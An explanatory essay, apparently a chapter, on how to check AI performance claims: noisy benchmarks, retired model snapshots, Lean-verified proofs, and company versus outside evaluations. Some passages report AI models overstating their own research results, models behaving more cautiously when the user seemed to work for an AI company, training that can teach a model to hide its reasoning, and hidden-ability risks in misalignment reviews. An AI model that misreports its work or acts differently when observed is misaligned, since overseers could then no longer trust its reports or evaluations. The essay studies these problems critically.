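The evidence for the rhythms is weak. The method breaks the series of scores into cycles of different lengths and keeps any cycle that is stronger than 95% of those in randomly shuffled data. It examined nearly 90 cycle lengths, so four or five should have passed by luck, and only six did. The total amount of variation is also a problem. Single answers had a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 0.26, so chance alone should give averages of ten answers a variance of

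0.26² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The variance of the actual series, calculated from the strengths that Tschisgale and Wulff report for the six cycles, was also about 0.0068. Chance can therefore explain nearly all of it. A small rhythm may still exist, and their advice to spread measurements over a full week does no harm. But a tester who fails to reproduce a result has little reason to blame the time of day.

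### Chance and settings

Most tests leave some randomness in the model's word choice, so the output differs from run to run by design. The output often varies even with the temperature set to zero, which should make every run identical.

This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds another 0.4, it gets 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. The chips that run language models add enormous numbers of values, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Usually the differences are too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes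 afterwards builds on a different text. This can happen at many points when a model reasons for thousands of words before it answers.

Repeated runs at temperature zero can therefore differ, but they are not independent. A tester cannot assume that one run is enough or count 50 runs as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much chance affects scores on mathematics tests. They ran nine small open-weight models 20 times each, changing only the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

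Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper end can't be right for AIME if the answers are independent, because chance on 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. The 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. In their table of final results, which covers more than 30 models, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 2 and 8 points. That is still a lot, given that researchers often announce improvements of a few points on this test.

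Test settings also affected the scores. Changing the temperature shifted some results by up to 15 points. Leaving out the standard formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions. A tight limit on answer length also lowered scores, because a model that runs out of room mid-reasoning never reaches the solution. One model scored 26.6% with both of the software packages used to run the test, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other.

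The hardware also affected scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different chips and memory, and average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of that gap is probably still chance, since averaging over several seeds reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then checked several published claims of progress. One claim concerned OpenRS, a family of models made by giving a small DeepSeek model further training by trial and error. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the original model ten times on AIME 2024 and got an average of 28.7%. The three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which is no clear improvement. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, did clearly better than the base model,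 with 37.0%. It also beat the base model on the 2025 edition of the competition, by 30.3% to 22.3%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues could do all this because the weights were public. The models they tested were much weaker than current ones, and other models' scores may not be equally noisy. The amount of noise depends on how many questions a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A strong model that always solves 29 of 30 problems will have a very stable score, even if the wording of its answers varies widely between runs.

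### A ten-point drop on thirty questions

Suppose a model scored 60% on a test of 30 questions in a published result, and someone repeats the test and gets 50%. The difference is three questions, which could be due to chance, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the result failed to reproduce.

Imagine, however, that the model always gets 10 of the questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10. Its average score is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Only the coin-flip questions vary, and the standard deviation of the number it gets right is

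√(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 questions, or about 5 points out of 100

The comparison involves two runs, and both vary. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the gap between them is larger than that of either run:

√2 × 5.3 ≈ 7.5 points

A drop of 10 points is only about 1.3 times this. By exact calculation, a second run scores at least 10 points below the first about 13% of the time, and the two differ by at least 10 points in either direction about 26% of the time. The drop from 60% to 50% is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed or that the first result was wrong. Likewise, a successor that scores 10 points higher on one run of such a test may be no better.

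If both testers average ten runs, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 2.4 points, and a 10-point drop would be very hard to attribute to luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests for this reason. But if the original tester made only one run, averaging ten new ones still leaves the standard deviation at about 5.5 points, because later runs can't reduce the luck in the first score. A model like this one scores 60% or more about once in 18 runs. That is rare enough to look meaningful, but such scores will still appear regularly in published papers, particularly if people are more likely to publish a good run than a bad one.

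A longer test also reduces noise. With 500 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation of a single run would be about 1.3 points. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results on a 500-question test, most standard deviations are below 2.

Ten runs on the same 30 problems give a good estimate of how the model does on those problems, but they don't show whether the problems are typical. Testing a claim about competition mathematics in general requires new problems, which makes the test a replication.

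### What the remedies restore

If the original paper names the *dated snapshot* used, later testers know which model to ask for and avoid the confusion over aliases. Journals have begun to encourage this through reporting checklists. However, the provider may still change things around the model, and the snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. The GPT-4o snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff studied is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants to check for daily rhythms has less than six weeks to collect new data.

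Notice periods can be short too. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and at least three for specialized versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Yet it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. That could make an important reproduction possible, but a reader who merely doubts a paper is unlikely to pay for it.

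*Promises to preserve weights* do not by themselves let outsiders repeat a test. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. Anthropic could therefore reopen an old model to settle a dispute, but outside testers can't use the model until the company gives them access. Even then, the old product's hidden instructions and tools may be harder to restore than the model itself.

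*Open weights* come closest to a full solution, because anyone who has kept a copy can rerun the old test or try new questions and a better harness. The tester still has to match the settings, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found an 8-point gap between clusters, and the largest open models need machines that few people own. Testers who use an open model through somebody else's service lose much of the advantage, and Sarkar lost half of the main ranking within weeks this way.

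An open model also cannot replace a closed one that is no longer available. Iuliano and colleagues gave their smart contract test to four open-weight models as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 found 90% of the flaws on average, Gemma 3 12B found 83% and Qwen 3.5 found 75%, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 found only about 30%. A researcher using an open model to check the claim about GPT-4 would have accepted it with Gemma and rejected it with DeepSeek or RWKV, without testing GPT-4 itself.

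*Saved outputs* can remain available when every other option is gone, although they don't let anyone run the model again. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, and could still use them to recalculate results, find mistakes in the analysis and compare the models' answers with the correct ones after the host had withdrawn half of the ranked models. Stanford HELM (2024), a project that tests language models on many benchmarks, still has files online with the requests and answers from a test of GPT-3.5's June 2023 snapshot, which OpenAI shut down in September 2024.

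People who did not save anything have to hope that somebody else did. In October 2026, a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum asked whether anyone had old outputs, logs or benchmark data from that snapshot, and a month later nobody had replied.

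## Checking what the system produced instead of the system

Readers can check some outputs without the system that produced them. Anyone can still look up the works GPT-3.5 cited, for example, but this is slow, and people can disagree about what counts as a match. Other checks of this kind are quick and leave no room for dispute.

### Two factors that anyone can multiply

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on large numbers that are each the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored one of them in September 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit (896-bit) number and its two 135-digit factors.

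A short program can multiply the factors in well under a second, and a reader can do part of the check on paper. The factors end in 7919 and 3489, which multiply to 27,629,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 9391. Two wrong primes would pass this test about once in 4,000 tries, but only the right ones can match all 270 digits.

However, nobody can tell from the factors alone how they were found. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", referring to a slightly smaller challenge number. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, pointed out the next day that anyone could confirm this with one division. Lu mentioned only paper and pencil as his method, perhaps as a joke, and a colleague suggested seven months of testing primes "by hand". Hall concluded that Lu had seemingly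 not used AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's AI agent. A later report, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models.

Hall also guessed that Lu had picked primes at random until one divided the number. That can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. On the first day, readers could be certain that the answer was correct and still be badly wrong about what had produced it.

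The factors of RSA-896 don't reveal how Claude found them, so that information has to come from published accounts. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's announcement, explains that Claude adapted an existing factoring program, CADO-NFS, to run on GPUs and managed the computation on up to 2,048 of them while they were otherwise idle. The underlying algorithm was no faster than before. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out at an average of about 1,100 GPUs. "Claude factored RSA-896" is a fair headline, but it leaves out the contributions of a person, an existing program and about a thousand GPUs, and it doesn't specify which snapshot of Claude was used.

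### What Lean checks

Most mathematical results have no check as simple as multiplication. *Lean* is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Checking a proof this way doesn't require trusting the model that wrote it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in an article on an earlier set of AI proofs.

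On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The Lean version gave people good reason to accept the proof before anyone could follow it.

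Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In a *unique game*, each variable takes one of *k* values, and each rule links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture says that for every small number ε there is some *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell games in which some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no choice satisfies more than ε of them. *NP-hard* means, roughly, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. To prove that a task is NP-hard, mathematicians give a fast procedure that translates a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one.

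Replacing "at least a fraction 1 − ε" with "all" in this statement would make the task easy. Choosing a value for one variable would then determine the values of all the variables connected to it, so a program would need to try only *k* starting values for each connected group.

An error in the definition of NP-hard could be worse. If the definition left out the requirement that the translation be fast, the translation could solve the original problem itself, however long that took, and then output a game of the right type. The theorem would be almost trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof under the name "Unique Games".

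Formal statements sometimes contain mistakes. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a discussion of an OpenAI blog post, Bailey (2022) noticed that one problem gave the formula for a function *g* to the function *f* instead. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI agreed that the statement was wrong. An error like this can make a problem's assumptions contradict each other. If a problem says that *f*(*x*) is both *ax* + *b* and *bx* + *a*, then setting *x* to zero gives *a* = *b*. If it also says that *a* and *b* differ, Lean can prove anything from it.

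Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI had released an earlier set of ten results with a file listing the main formal statements and the axioms behind each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. People still need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but they can know the proof is valid without reading it, however long it is.

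Some statements are easier to check than others. Another result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. A statement of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to check because it also has to define the games and what it means for a problem to be hard.

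Four days after the release, only 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A reader who wants to rely on one of the results should therefore first check whether it has a Lean proof.

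A formal statement may also be narrower than the announcement, and Lean can confirm only the formal statement. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, without showing it. When the company later published the proof and a Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that they narrowed the original claim.

### A proof checked by experts

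When a proof has no formal version, specialists have to read it. One example concerns two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. In the 3SUM problem, a program receives three sets of whole numbers and has to say whether it can pick one number from each so that they add up to zero. Trying every combination takes about *n*³ steps for sets of size *n*, and better methods take about *n*². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower that exponent to a fixed number below 2. In February, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) still called the hypothesis central to its field.

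The other assumption was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Standard methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* points, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent to a fixed number below 3. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that a group of problems, including this one, either all have algorithms with such a lower exponent or all lack them.

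*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both hypotheses in October 2026. Its algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and outsiders could not run that model.

Timing the new 3SUM algorithm on a computer would not test the claim. Apart from constant factors, it gains a factor of *n*^0.0008 over the old methods. For sets of a million numbers that is about 1%. To be twice as fast, it would need sets of size

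n = 2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250 ≈ 10^376

No computer could hold that many numbers, so the evidence has to come from the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, which is a more demanding check than reading it because it is hard to improve a proof without understanding why it works. Vassilevska Williams co-wrote both earlier papers, on 3SUM and on shortest routes, and knew the problems unusually well.

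Specialists checking a proof can miss a gap that Lean's kernel would reject, and readers outside the field have to trust them. But specialists are much less likely than Lean to accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Their work also makes it harder to tell what the model did, because the published argument is partly theirs and the model's own version may have given a smaller improvement.

### What a correct answer leaves open

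All of these results are existence claims with very strong evidence, but a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, which a rate claim would have to count. OpenAI published some figures on this with its October release. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to about 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, while many of the rest solve only special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

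Even the 6% applies only to those problems and that amount of effort. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard and the model worked equally long on each.

The failures also affect the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars. If that average leaves out the failed attempts, and each failure cost about as much as a success, the total per released result is about 11 times higher, or roughly 1,100 to 11,000 dollars. That is still cheap for a major theorem, but a mathematician who wants one particular problem solved would be paying for an attempt that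 will probably fail.

Readers also can't tell much from a finished proof about how much people helped. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the other prompts hinted at the solutions. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing.

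The last unknown is how often the system would succeed again. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, which only someone with access to the models could do.

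Outsiders can't easily make up for this later by giving the problem to a newer model. Once a proof or the factors of RSA-896 are public, they may be in the newer model's training data. Publishing a correct answer lets everyone check it, but makes the problem much less useful as a test.

### Correct answers that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom looked into the claim and found that GPT-5 had located solutions in already published papers and had not produced any original proofs. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians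 for 80 Years*.

The cause was partly a misunderstanding of the word "open". On Bloom's website, it meant that Bloom knew of no published solution, which is much weaker than saying none existed.

Checking the mathematics would not have caught the mistake. The problems did have solutions, and a Lean version of each would have passed, but the post was wrong to claim that GPT-5 had come up with them. A more accurate post would have said that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that a specialist had listed as open. That still shows a useful and impressive ability to search the literature.

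When OpenAI announced the unit distance result seven months later, Bloom checked it too and confirmed it, according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had asked Gowers for the commentary. Bloom's verdict probably deserves more weight than Gowers's, because Bloom had publicly rejected the company's previous claim.

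No search can prove that an answer appears nowhere in the literature, but an unsuccessful search is stronger evidence when more people would have noticed an earlier solution. The Unique Games Conjecture had occupied specialists for over two decades, and a published proof would have been famous. A solution to a minor problem on a long list could easily go unnoticed in an old paper, perhaps under a different name or as a step towards something else.

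### When the check is itself an experiment

A new method for training AI models can also outlast the system that produced it. But reading the method isn't enough to tell whether it works. Someone has to train one model with it and another without it, under the same conditions, and repeat the comparison often enough to rule out chance.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and neither model had seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for instance, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable 5's to 50.2.

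Both models' write-ups overstated the results, so someone who read only the write-ups would have overrated both methods. Lean rejects a theorem if the proof doesn't support it, but no automatic check rejects an overstated claim in a research report.

Epoch AI could judge the methods because it already had a good human answer to compare them with. Researchers who ask a model for something new have no such answer. They can measure whether the new method beats the old one, but they can't easily tell whether a small gain is the best available or a much better solution exists.

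The test is also hard to repeat on newer models. Epoch AI tested two, but both already had information about the human method. They did better than Sol and Fable 5, though neither fully solved the task, and their scores don't measure how well they would have done without that information.

Other researchers could still test Sol's and Fable 5's methods after both models are retired, as long as someone keeps the code. But each test would require new training runs, so most readers will have to rely on the write-up alone.

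## Weighing a company's account of its own model

Companies usually publish a new model's scores on the day they release it, and sometimes months before. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests until they get the model, and may not be able to even then if the questions are private. They have to rely on the company, which has a large financial stake in how the model looks. The figures are still worth considering, because outright false numbers seem to be rare. Most of the trouble comes from what a company compares, what it leaves out, and what it tests instead of the product it sells.

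### True numbers, misleading comparisons

In July 2024, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, examined several launch announcements. Its main example, now dated, was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had published a table in which Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a series of benchmarks. Opus scored 84.9% against GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval, a test of writing code, and about 50% against 36% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level reasoning. On MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.8% against 86.4%.

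Anthropic compared Opus with GPT-4 using scores from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Many readers took the comparison to mean that Opus was much better than the GPT-4 they could use at the time. In a footnote, Anthropic mentioned that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found nothing special about the prompts. The scores were higher because the team had used GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both were tested.

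Chan didn't dispute any number in Anthropic's table. The claim that Opus beats GPT-4 was true of GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot but doubtful for the versions in use when the table was published. Chan thought Opus was slightly better than those versions too, based on using the models. Readers may therefore have reached the right conclusion from poor evidence, but they would still have badly overestimated the margin.

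Unequal prompting can have the same effect. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, next to lower scores for rival models. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, and the other models had not. It scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others, which cuts its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed in the caption how it had tested GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the rivals had gone without the extra reasoning. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the missing ones.

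An average can also hide the results that matter most to users. Google's PaLM models scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. But the OpenAI model was much better at code and mathematics, and it improved when prompted to reason in steps, while PaLM often got worse. Chan reports that people came to consider the OpenAI model better for most purposes.

Chan advised distrusting the headline and reading the details, because "specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct". This judgment comes from experience as a tester, not from a count of cases, and it has exceptions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited a survey about the use of its models as evidence that they could not yet automate research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reviewed the report and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing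 answer as a "no". The error was small, and METR had more serious objections to Anthropic's conclusions from the survey.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic described Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, so most readers could not check what the company wrote. Admirers repeated one result in particular, from a test based on the Firefox browser. Mythos turned software flaws into working attacks 72% of the time, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time.

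A sceptic objected that the test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's critical defences. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

Both figures come from Anthropic's own tests. They show that Mythos could exploit two particular flaws very reliably but seldom succeeded without them. Neither figure is the chance of breaking into a browser in use today, with its defences on and those flaws repaired. A 4.4% success rate can still be serious if an attacker can keep trying, since 50 independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

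Comparing Mythos's 4.4% with Opus 4.6's 1% would be unfair to Mythos, because Opus still had the two easy flaws available and would presumably have done no better without them. The objection therefore refutes the impression that Mythos could break into a real browser about three times in four, but not the claim that it was far ahead of Opus 4.6 at this task.

The sceptic also cited an independent analysis in which much smaller open models found many of the flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. That weakens any claim that only Mythos could find them. It has little bearing on the 72%, which measured turning flaws into attacks, a separate and often harder job. The strength of the comparison also depends on how much help the smaller models had, since a model has much less to search if someone points it to the right part of a program.

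Another complaint was that Mythos may have memorised benchmark questions. Anthropic argued that memorisation could not explain most of the model's gains on the benchmarks the company had checked. Yet the scores fell considerably when Anthropic counted only the 20% of questions that Mythos was least likely to have memorised. Some of its success on the full benchmarks may therefore have come from memory. But questions that resemble nothing in the training data may also be harder, and it is impossible to tell from the drop alone how much each factor contributed.

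A commenter replied that the sceptic was doubting only one side. The commenter argued that companies don't normally advertise a business product by warning that it may be extremely dangerous, or publish long accounts of their own mistakes. Anthropic had admitted, for instance, that it had accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect its training, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this mistake.

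The admission about training is the better of the commenter's two examples, because it was embarrassing and brought Anthropic little benefit. A warning that a model is dangerous is more ambiguous, since a model that can attack browsers is also impressive. The sceptic suggested that Anthropic might be building excitement about a product it wasn't ready to release, ahead of selling shares to the public. There is little evidence for that motive, and a company that wants attention could still have reported the 72% accurately. Anthropic also reported the number that undercut the 72%.

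A company that publishes a poor result for its own model may not keep doing so. Anthropic reported a clear drop in Claude Opus 4.7's score on a test of handling long texts, and said it had kept the test in "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. The test piles up distractions to trick the model, which Anthropic considered unlike the way people use long documents. That may well be a good reason, but when a company drops a test on which its models got worse, people who read only its later reports won't know about the decline.

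### When outsiders got the model

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%.

The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a set of 290. For scores of 25% and 10% on tests of those sizes, the standard deviations are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the difference. The gap is about four times that.

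The gap had several innocent explanations. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and that differences between the problem sets might have contributed. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, confirmed that the public version was a different model. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The 25% score was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but its customers got a different version under the same name.

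Keeping the questions private gave less protection than it appeared to, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned this only after the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The lower score in April doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the changes to the model and its computing could account for the whole gap, but nobody outside the company could verify that OpenAI had kept the agreement.

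In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

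Meta responded that it often experiments with custom versions, and its announcement had used the word "experimental". It denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Few readers would have guessed from one word that they could not download the highly rated model. They found out within days because anyone could run the released weights, whereas o3's users had to wait four months for a model they could test.

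Both cases fit Chan's rule that specific figures are usually correct. Each figure seems to have been correct for some model but gave people the wrong idea about the model they could use.

They say very little about how often this happens. People remember o3 and Llama 4 because the gaps were large, and journalists rarely write about an announced score that a tester has confirmed. The two cases prove that leading companies have advertised scores their released models didn't match, which is an existence claim. A rate claim would require a list of every score announced over some period and a retest of a random sample. Even if ten randomly chosen scores all held up, the share of bad ones could still be as high as

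1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

by the same 95% standard that testers use for a run of failures. Nor can one case each show whether Meta is less reliable than OpenAI. Anyone who collected only confirmed scores would go wrong in the other direction.

### Scores that are too low

A company launching a product wants high scores, but when it argues that the product is safe to release, it benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A tester can get low scores unintentionally by making too little effort.

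On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the version before it. METR had earlier got 0.51 from that older version on the same tasks, more than twice what Anthropic got from the newer one. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in the test. But 0.24 was still far from the limit of what Claude could do.

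The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first gave a model one attempt at its test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a gap this large, since a model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The lower score is more relevant unless users can easily recognise a good result.

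Companies sometimes report high scores and still conclude that the danger is low. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. It judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but had not yet reached that point, and it didn't explain what result would have changed that judgment. The judgment may have been correct, but without a stated threshold, outsiders couldn't check it even if they accepted every score.

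Chan describes a similar problem with OpenAI's earlier study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. OpenAI divided the task into five stages. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better on all five, and students did better on three. But OpenAI tested each stage separately and in effect lowered the usual 5% threshold for a chance result to 1%, so it reported no significant effect. This correction is standard when success on any one of the five tests would count as a discovery. An attacker would need to complete every stage, however, and Chan argues that OpenAI should have added the results together. When they are combined, the improvement is significant.

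A model may also behave slightly differently for the company's own staff than for customers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. The effects were small on average, so they are unlikely to explain a gap like o3's. They could matter more in tests of how a model behaves than in tests of whether it can solve an equation.

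### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but objected that the report's survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field since its release. Someone who read only Anthropic's report might have accepted the correct conclusion on weak evidence or reasonably rejected it.

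METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had acknowledged some of this uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

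Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check that judgment because they can't see the examples. Readers do know that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. METR states that the company removed nothing and that its comments changed none of the conclusions. METR also describes the review as fairly lightweight and says it used no evidence beyond the internal report.

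METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

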